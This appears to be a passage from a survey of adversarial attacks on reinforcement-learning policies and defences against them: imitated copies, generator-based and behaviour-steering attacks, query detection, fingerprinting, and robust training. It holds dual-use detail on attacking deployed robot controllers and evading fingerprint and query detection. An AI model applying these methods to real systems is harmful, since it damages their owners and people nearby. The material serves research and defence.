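Robust Sarsa can learn from recordings, like an imitated copy, and aims at low return, like a learned attacker. But the search needs the gradient of the victim's action with respect to its observation, so Zhang and colleagues class it as a white-box attack. An attacker with only recordings could use an imitated copy in place of the victim's policy π. Fan and colleagues' attack has a similar structure, with a recovered safety constraint in place of Q and a surrogate in place of the victim.

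The attacker doesn't seem to need the value network from the victim's own training. On all four robots, an attack that used that network did less damage than Robust Sarsa. On Ant, it left the victim with 4,934 points, compared with 268. (The Robust Sarsa figures are the best of 30 settings.)

### Natural-looking frames

Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from the complaint that transfer isn't guaranteed. They also object that FGSM scatters noise over the whole screen, which looks unnatural. Their attack redraws the frame:

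1. An encoder compresses the clean frame into a short list of features.
2. The attacker adds a learned perturbation to these features.
3. A generator turns the altered features back into a full frame.
4. The victim acts on that frame, and the attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward.

A discriminator, trained to tell clean frames from generated ones, pushes the generator towards realistic frames. Further loss terms keep the features close to a normal distribution, keep the total pixel change small, and favour the action that the victim rates lowest. For the last term, the attacker must know which action the victim rates lowest in each state, not just which one it chooses.

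The victims were A3C policies for Atari games, and the attacker trained for 800,000 steps. For comparison, Yu and Sun crafted perturbations on surrogates whose architecture differed from the victim's. The table gives average scores over ten trials.

| Game | No attack | Strongest transferred attack | Yu and Sun's attack | Strongest direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.8 | 44.4 | 38.2 | 3.5 |
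| Pong | 20.6 | 19.5 | −12.1 | −21.0 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,890 | 1,767 | 250 |

In the Pong experiment, the attack failed to transfer. With ε = 0.001, FGSM lowered the score to −20.7 when it used the victim's own gradient, but left it at 20.6 when it used the surrogate's. The 2017 Atari experiments used the same architecture for surrogates and victims, so guessing the architecture wrong may weaken an attack more than those results suggest.

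In the other two games, the new attack was only slightly stronger than the best transferred one, though it changed the frames less. In Pong, it changed each pixel by 0.000155 on average. If the frames measured 84 by 84, the total change equals switching about one pixel from black to white. The changes were concentrated around the paddle that was about to meet the ball. Yu and Sun didn't include transferred L1 attacks, which also concentrate their changes. Those would have been a fairer comparison because they transferred best in earlier experiments.

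Training also appears to be delicate. Removing any one of the three further loss terms left the Pong victim scoring 20 or more, as if it had not been attacked. Even removing the limit on pixel changes had this effect, though it should have made the attack easier.

### SEBA

SEBA, a 2025 attack by Huang, Jin and colleagues, also trains a generator, but guides it with a learned value model. This shadow model, Q, estimates the return the victim will collect under attack. Training alternates between two 5,000-step stages for 20 rounds, because training everything together was unstable.

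The first stage trains Q while the generator G stays fixed. The victim acts on perturbed frames s′ = s + G(s). Training moves Q's estimate for each step towards the reward just received plus γ times Q's estimate for the victim's action on the next perturbed frame.

In the second stage, Q stays fixed and the generator learns to minimise

$$-\log D(s')+\lambda\,Q(s',a)$$

where D is a discriminator that estimates whether a frame is clean. The generator therefore looks for realistic frames with low predicted return.

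It isn't obvious why this works. The victim returns its action as plain numbers, so the gradient reaches the generator only through the frame that Q takes as input. But for a fixed action, altering the frame doesn't change what the robot does next. Q has presumably learned which kinds of perturbed frames tend to precede low rewards. In one test that fits this explanation, a walking robot under attack scored 118 points instead of 36 when Q learned from clean frames.

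The third component is a world model, which learns to predict the next frame and reward. It generates four imagined steps for every real one, cutting the steps taken in the real environment from 800,000 to 160,000. But the attack still queries the victim for an action on every imagined frame, so the number of queries stays at 800,000. An imitated copy of the victim could answer many of those queries instead.

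Huang, Jin and colleagues tested SEBA on five simulated-robot tasks with SAC victims that see camera images. The victims earned 718 to 944 points without an attack and 0.3 to 36 with SEBA. Against the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues, they still earned 272 to 631 points, even after the attacker had trained for 4 million steps, probably because it had to choose 21,168 pixel changes at once. SimBA, a search that queries the victim 400 times before each move, reduced the scores to between 3 and 69 points. That is fairly close to SEBA's result, but SimBA makes as many queries in 2,000 moves as SEBA does in all its training.

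On Atari, with half as much interaction, SEBA lowered the score from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 21 to 3 in Pong and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien. PA-AD, a learned attacker that also uses the victim's gradients, lowered the scores further in all three games after 2 million steps.

Some of the attacks that SEBA was compared with look weak. One used the victim's own gradient with a stated budget of about 0.03, yet the Pong score stayed at 15. In Yu and Sun's test, a budget one-thirtieth as large reduced a different Pong policy to nearly the lowest score. SEBA's victim may have been unusually robust, or the comparison attack may have been poorly tuned. The comparisons also included no transferred attack, so they don't show whether an attacker would do better to use the 800,000 queries to train a copy of the victim.

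### Steering the victim towards a chosen behaviour

With a different objective for the generator, SEBA could also push one component of the victim's action into a narrow range at least 91% of the time. The behaviour imitation attack (BIA), introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024), aims to control everything the victim does.

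In BIA, the attacker demonstrates the behaviour they want, then trains a perturbation policy, without imitating the victim, until the attacked victim behaves like the demonstrations. The training can use GAIL, with the discriminator comparing the demonstrations with the attacked victim's behaviour instead of a copy's. The discriminator's output replaces the reward function that other learned attackers need.

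In one version of BIA, the attacker observes the victim's actions. In another, which Yamabe and colleagues call "no-box", the attacker observes only the sequence of states. Even then, the victim must keep acting on perturbed observations throughout training.

In tests on a simulated robot arm, BIA used 20 demonstration episodes of the task opposite to the one the victim had learned. Under this attack, a victim trained to open a window earned 3,962 points for closing it, compared with 4,543 for a policy trained to close it. The no-box version reached 4,036, and random noise reached 947. PGD with full access to the victim reached only 1,666, because it matched the desired action one step at a time without planning ahead. PGD on an imitated copy of the victim would probably do no better.

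The attack is much less effective when the desired behaviour is very different from anything the victim does. Under attack, a victim trained to close a window earned only 566 of 4,508 points for opening it. Like other learned attackers, BIA also works less well on images.

### What each attack costs

The table compares these methods with attacks through surrogates. The interaction counts come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

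| Attack | Access to the victim | Preparation | Work per attacked step | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated copy with FGSM or PGD | Recorded observations and actions | 100 recorded episodes for Zhang and colleagues | One or more gradients on the copy | A different action now |
| Fan and colleagues' surrogate | Recorded observations and actions | 6,000 recorded steps and 12,000 in the environment | 25 gradients on the attacker's own models | An unsafe next state |
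| Robust Sarsa | Recordings with rewards, and the victim's gradient | Fitting a value function to the recordings | Gradients through the victim | Low return |
| Learned attacker | The running victim and its rewards | 500 games of simplified Pong, or 4 million steps on images | One pass through the attacker's network | Low return |
| Yu and Sun | The same, and the victim's least preferred action | 800,000 steps | One pass | Low return |
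| SEBA | The running victim and its rewards | 160,000 steps and 800,000 queries | One pass | Low return |
| BIA | The running victim | 20 demonstrations, and training on the victim | One pass | A chosen behaviour |

Finite-difference attacks and searches such as SimBA need no preparation, but they query the victim hundreds or thousands of times before each move.

The choice depends mainly on whether the attacker can practise on the victim. An attacker who has bought the same controller can run it in a simulator for as long as they like, and an attack learned this way will probably do more damage than one prepared on a copy. If the only available victim is a single deployed robot that takes 20 actions a second, 4 million steps of practice would take about 56 hours, and the owner would see the robot fail repeatedly. A copy built from recordings lets the attacker prepare without disturbing the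 robot.

An attacker could also combine the approaches by training a learned attacker on an imitated copy, which would need no contact with the victim beyond the recordings. Pan and colleagues did something similar with retrained surrogates, but none of the studies in the table tried it with an imitated copy. The main risk is that the learned attacker would learn to exploit the copy's errors, especially in states the recordings don't cover.

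## Defences against copying and against transferred perturbations

A defender can make the victim harder to copy or less sensitive to perturbations crafted using a copy. The evidence for reducing sensitivity is stronger, because researchers have tested it against attackers with full access to the victim. Protections against copying have had fewer tests, and one largely failed once the observer adapted to it.

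### Making the victim's actions less informative

Behzadan and Hsu end *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* with a sketch of a defence, constrained randomisation of policy (CRoP). The victim sometimes takes a random action instead of its best one, but only if the alternative costs little. An observer then gets a noisier record, and the owner gives up a limited amount of return. The algorithm as printed does the reverse. It allows an alternative action a′ if

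$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a') \ge \Omega_{\max}$$

where a is the best action and Ω_max is the largest loss the owner will tolerate. Suppose the best action is worth 10, the others are worth 9.9 and 2, and the owner tolerates a loss of 0.5. The printed rule rejects the action worth 9.9 and allows the one worth 2. Behzadan and Hsu didn't test the defence, so the error affects none of their results.

*Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2021) uses the correct inequality. The victim takes its best action with probability δ. Otherwise it picks at random among the actions whose value is less than ρ below the best, if there are any. If the victim's action values are accurate, the expected loss is at most N(1 − δ)ρ over N steps, or (1 − δ)ρ/(1 − γ) with discounting.

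Two of their Breakout settings show the trade-off. If γ = 0.99, the discounted bound is 1 with δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02, and 10 with δ = 0 and ρ = 0.1. In the first setting, the victim took a random alternative on 23% of steps, and ten episodes lasted 51,686 steps in total. In the second, it took an alternative on 92% of steps, and ten episodes lasted only 8,450. A game of Breakout ends when the player runs out of balls, so the looser bound probably hurt the victim's play.

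In Breakout, Space Invaders and CartPole, copies trained with DQfD on the noisy recordings generally scored lower early in training than copies of an ordinary victim. DQfD then learns from its own play, so noise in the recordings may only delay the copy's learning. Piazza and Behzadan didn't test whether perturbations crafted on these copies transferred less well, or whether an attacker who knew about CRoP could evade the defence.

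Such an attacker could average out the noise. Piazza and Behzadan calculate that an observer needs an average of 1/δ recordings of a state to see the best action there, or only two when δ is 0.5. If the best action is also the most frequent one, behaviour cloning will recover it from enough data.

CRoP might even help an attacker craft perturbations. An ordinary DQN always takes the top-valued action, so its behaviour doesn't show which decisions were nearly tied. Under CRoP, a change of action in the same state reveals that the victim assigns nearly equal values to two actions, and a small perturbation can flip such a decision.

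Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, train several policies together and pick one at random for each episode. Each policy completes the task, but a copy that looks only at the current state learns a blend of them. If one policy makes a detour to the left where another goes right, the blend may wander back and forth. Training maximises

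$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{return of the ensemble}\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{return of the blend}\right]$$

where β sets how much the owner will sacrifice to spoil the copy. The test was a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent loses a point per step until it reaches one corner. An ensemble of two policies averaged −16.2, and a copy trained on a million recorded steps averaged −44.3. The owner paid for this too, since an optimal policy averages −9.

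Zhan and colleagues also tested an observer with memory, which inferred from the episode so far which policy was playing. In these preliminary tests, the difference between the ensemble's return and the copy's became small. The copies that Zhao and colleagues used to attack Atari policies already read the recent history, so this defence would probably fail against existing methods.

An owner who publishes recordings can alter them first. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) aims to make robot demonstrations unsuitable for training a new policy while barely affecting policies that are already trained. This can't protect a robot that the attacker records directly.

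### Hiding scores, watching queries and keeping secrets

If the victim returns only its chosen action, an attacker can't distil its action values or estimate gradients by finite differences. The attacker can still use queries to find where decisions change, but needs many more of these queries.

An owner can also look for unusual queries. Finite differences require thousands of nearly identical observations, and Stealthy Imitation starts with inputs far outside the normal range, so a detector should flag both. DAgger's queries come from running the copy in the environment and look much more normal. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts, and *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) covers ways to evade detectors that assume a single client.

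Neither measure has any effect on an attacker who only watches normal operation. That attacker sends no queries and doesn't need scores.

Keeping the training algorithm secret doesn't help much either. Chen and colleagues' classifier could usually identify the algorithm from actions alone, and Behzadan and Hsu attacked a PPO policy through copies trained with value-based methods rather than PPO.

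To defend against a passive observer, the owner has to limit what the observer can record. Encrypting the actions helps only somewhat, because Inkawhich and colleagues found that attacks built on surrogates trained on observations alone can still do damage. Authenticating the observations would be more effective, because the policy could reject any frame that someone altered on its way from the camera, however good the attacker's copy is. It wouldn't stop malware that alters the frame after the check, or a printed patch in front of the lens.

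### Proving theft afterwards

An owner has to train a watermark into the policy, and imitation can remove it, as it did in Chen and colleagues' CartPole test. A fingerprint instead uses a quirk that the policy already has.

FLARE, the fingerprinting method of Tekgul and Asokan, depends on perturbations that do not transfer. The owner trains five more policies with the victim's algorithm and architecture, then searches for a fixed pattern, or mask, that makes the victim act wrongly but leaves the other five unaffected. To test a suspect policy, a trusted judge adds the mask to its observations for 40 steps and compares the suspect's actions with those the victim would take. If they agree at least half the time, the mask counts as a vote for theft. The judge uses up to ten masks, and the majority decides. The masks change each input by at most 0.05, or about 13 grey levels.

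The victims were A2C, DQN and PPO policies for Pong and MsPacman. Unmodified stolen copies almost always agreed with the victim, and no independently trained policy received a majority of votes for theft. One or two masks occasionally transferred to these independent policies, so a verdict requires several masks.

FLARE's formula for selecting masks scores each one by the largest disagreement between the victim and any of the five other policies, so a mask can pass even if it transfers to four of them. Using the smallest disagreement would prevent this.

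Tekgul and Asokan also tested whether thieves could avoid detection by training a stolen policy further. Stolen Pong policies still received at least nine votes out of ten after 200 more episodes. In MsPacman, further training often removed the fingerprint but also made the policy play worse. After 100 episodes, one PPO policy was not identified by any of the ten masks, and its score had fallen 40% of the way from normal to the worst possible, exactly the limit that Tekgul and Asokan had set for tolerable damage. A thief who tuned the training more carefully might lose less performance.

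Another thief used a detector called Visual Foresight, which predicts the next frame from earlier ones and compares the actions the policy would choose for the predicted and actual frames. If the actions differ too much, the policy takes the one chosen for the predicted frame. This didn't hide the theft, because the mask had also corrupted the earlier frames. The failure also matters to owners, who might want to use the same detector to protect a victim from perturbations.

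Adversarial training let the thief avoid detection in Pong. The retrained policy agreed with the victim on only 4% of masked observations and lost no return. In MsPacman, the best retrained policy still received six votes for theft. Adversarial training failed in Pong when the owner had made the victim robust before choosing the masks.

FLARE's tests didn't include copies made by imitation. Perturbations that transfer from a copy to the victim might also transfer the other way, and then the copies most useful for an attack would be the easiest to recognise. Fingerprints and watermarks deter people from selling or openly using a stolen policy. But an attacker who uses the copy only to craft perturbations can keep it private, so no judge will test it.

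### Raising the budget for every surrogate

In the linear approximation, a transferred attack needs a budget of m/(A‖g‖₁), where m is the victim's margin, ‖g‖₁ is its sensitivity and A is the surrogate's gradient agreement. Robust training raises m relative to ‖g‖₁, which increases the required budget by the same factor for every surrogate whose A stays the same. In the earlier invented example, reducing ‖g‖₁ from 250 to 50 would raise the budget from 0.002 to 0.01 for a direct attack, and from 0.02 to 0.1 for a surrogate with A = 0.1.

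A defence against transferred perturbations has to make the victim less sensitive to changes in its input. Making the victim's gradient hard to compute hinders a direct attack, but an attacker with a surrogate doesn't use that gradient.

#### Training with noise

Random noise is the simplest perturbation to train against, but it is a poor substitute for a crafted one because the effects of its random signs mostly cancel. If all inputs matter equally, a Pong policy that barely withstands noise of 0.05 could still change its action under a direct perturbation of 0.0003, or a transferred one of 0.003 with A = 0.1. With four equally important inputs, as there might be in CartPole, noise needs to be only twice as large as a direct perturbation to have the same effect, so noise training should protect such policies better.

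Noise training did not stop the surrogate-based attacks of Fan and colleagues or of Inkawhich and colleagues.

#### Adversarial training and smoothness

Adversarial training uses crafted perturbations instead of noise. In the simplest form, an attacker perturbs the policy's observations during training. This often works poorly in reinforcement learning because a policy that makes mistakes under attack also collects poor experience to learn from. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the gains from early attempts at this as limited.

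Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, which introduced Robust Sarsa, models the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). The attacker shows the policy a false state from an allowed set B(s), while the environment continues from the true state s. In a three-state example where the attacker may show any state as any other, the best ordinary policy earns 100 without an attack and nothing under one. A policy that ignores the state it is shown and chooses actions at random earns 50 in both cases. Under attack, no single policy in this example is best from every starting state.

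Since an optimal policy may not exist, they looked for a way to limit the damage. They prove that the loss of return is at most

$$2\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)R_{\max}\,\max_{s}\,\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\right)$$

where D_TV is the total variation distance, the most by which the probability of any set of actions can change. Like Russo and Proutiere's limit, this one also covers transferred attacks. As a guarantee, however, it is weak. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is informative only if no perturbation can change those probabilities by more than about half a percentage point.

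The theorem's main use was to motivate a penalty on sensitivity. The policy keeps playing on clean observations, and an extra term in the training loss measures how much its behaviour could change within the budget. For DQN the term is

$$\sum_s \max\left(\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\left(Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\right),\,-c\right)$$

with a* the action the network prefers on the clean observation. The penalty keeps falling until a* leads every rival by at least c under the worst perturbation found, so it trains the network directly for a margin that survives the attack. The PPO version penalises the largest shift in the centre of the action distribution.

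The table gives average scores without an attack before the arrow and under a ten-step PGD attack after it. The attack has full access and a budget of one grey level.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | Adversarial training on half the frames | DQN with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 → −21.0 | 10.1 → −21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 → 0.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

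The penalised policies in the table used a method that computes an upper limit on how far the network's output can move. The method can also produce certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within the budget can change a given action. In the episodes tested, the certificates covered every action in Pong and Freeway, 98% in BankHeist and 48% in RoadRunner. An attacker can't get around a certificate by choosing a better surrogate, but can exceed the budget. Chen and colleagues' Pong attack used a perturbation 38 times the budget. Korkmaz's perturbations, computed on ordinary policies, severely harmed policies trained with a related method.

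On the simulated Humanoid robot, the strongest of five attacks reduced an ordinary PPO policy's return from 5,271 to 884, but reduced a penalised policy's return only from 6,624 to 6,074. On Hopper, another simulated robot, the penalised policy still lost 60% of its return. The attacks had full access to the defended policies, and one of them, Robust Sarsa, learned a new value function for each policy, so the test covered attackers who adapt to the defence. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues alternated between training the policy and training an attacker.

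Certifying the return is harder than certifying actions. If a perturbation can change the action at n steps and m actions are possible at each step, a direct check would need to follow up to mⁿ paths. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) addresses guarantees on the return.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines the PPO penalty with training on perturbations from a frozen, ordinary policy. The defended policy therefore trains on transferred attacks, but all of them come from one surrogate. An attacker who copies the finished policy may find perturbations that this training did not cover.

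*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) lets the learner use the true state to compute its training targets while it acts on perturbed observations. The learner must know the attacker's budget or an upper limit on it. The method does not cover attacks that change a frame's content beyond that budget, including some that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies such attacks.

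### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training could also help attackers. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 kinds of image classifier adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. In the main transfer test, they crafted perturbations of up to 16 grey levels on four surrogates of each type and applied them to eight targets of each type. The table shows how many of the perturbed photographs the targets still classified correctly.

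| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training protected a target from perturbations made on ordinary surrogates but left it more vulnerable to those made on adversarially trained surrogates. The results include photographs that the targets would have misclassified without any perturbation, but this can't explain the difference between surrogates, because the targets were the same.

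One explanation is that adversarial training makes models rely on similar features, which raises A. In the invented example, if the attacker's surrogate also became robust and A rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the budget for a transferred attack would fall from 0.1 back to 0.02. A direct attack would still need five times its original budget, so a test with full access would not reveal the problem.

Nobody seems to have tested this on reinforcement-learning policies. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the Robust Sarsa attack with and without its penalty on sharp changes in the value function. Against an ordinary PPO policy, the attack with the smoother value function reduced the return to 779 on Hopper and 914 on Walker2d, compared with 2,757 and 2,225 without the penalty. On Humanoid the smoother version was the weaker attack, with a return of 1,036 compared with 716. They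 tried several penalty strengths and kept the most damaging, which favours the smoother version. The attack also used the victim's own gradient, so the value function wasn't a surrogate for the policy.

A direct test would be to train surrogates with and without the SA-MDP penalty and use both to attack the same ordinary and robust victims. An attacker could also add the penalty while training an imitated copy, whether or not the victim's owner used it.
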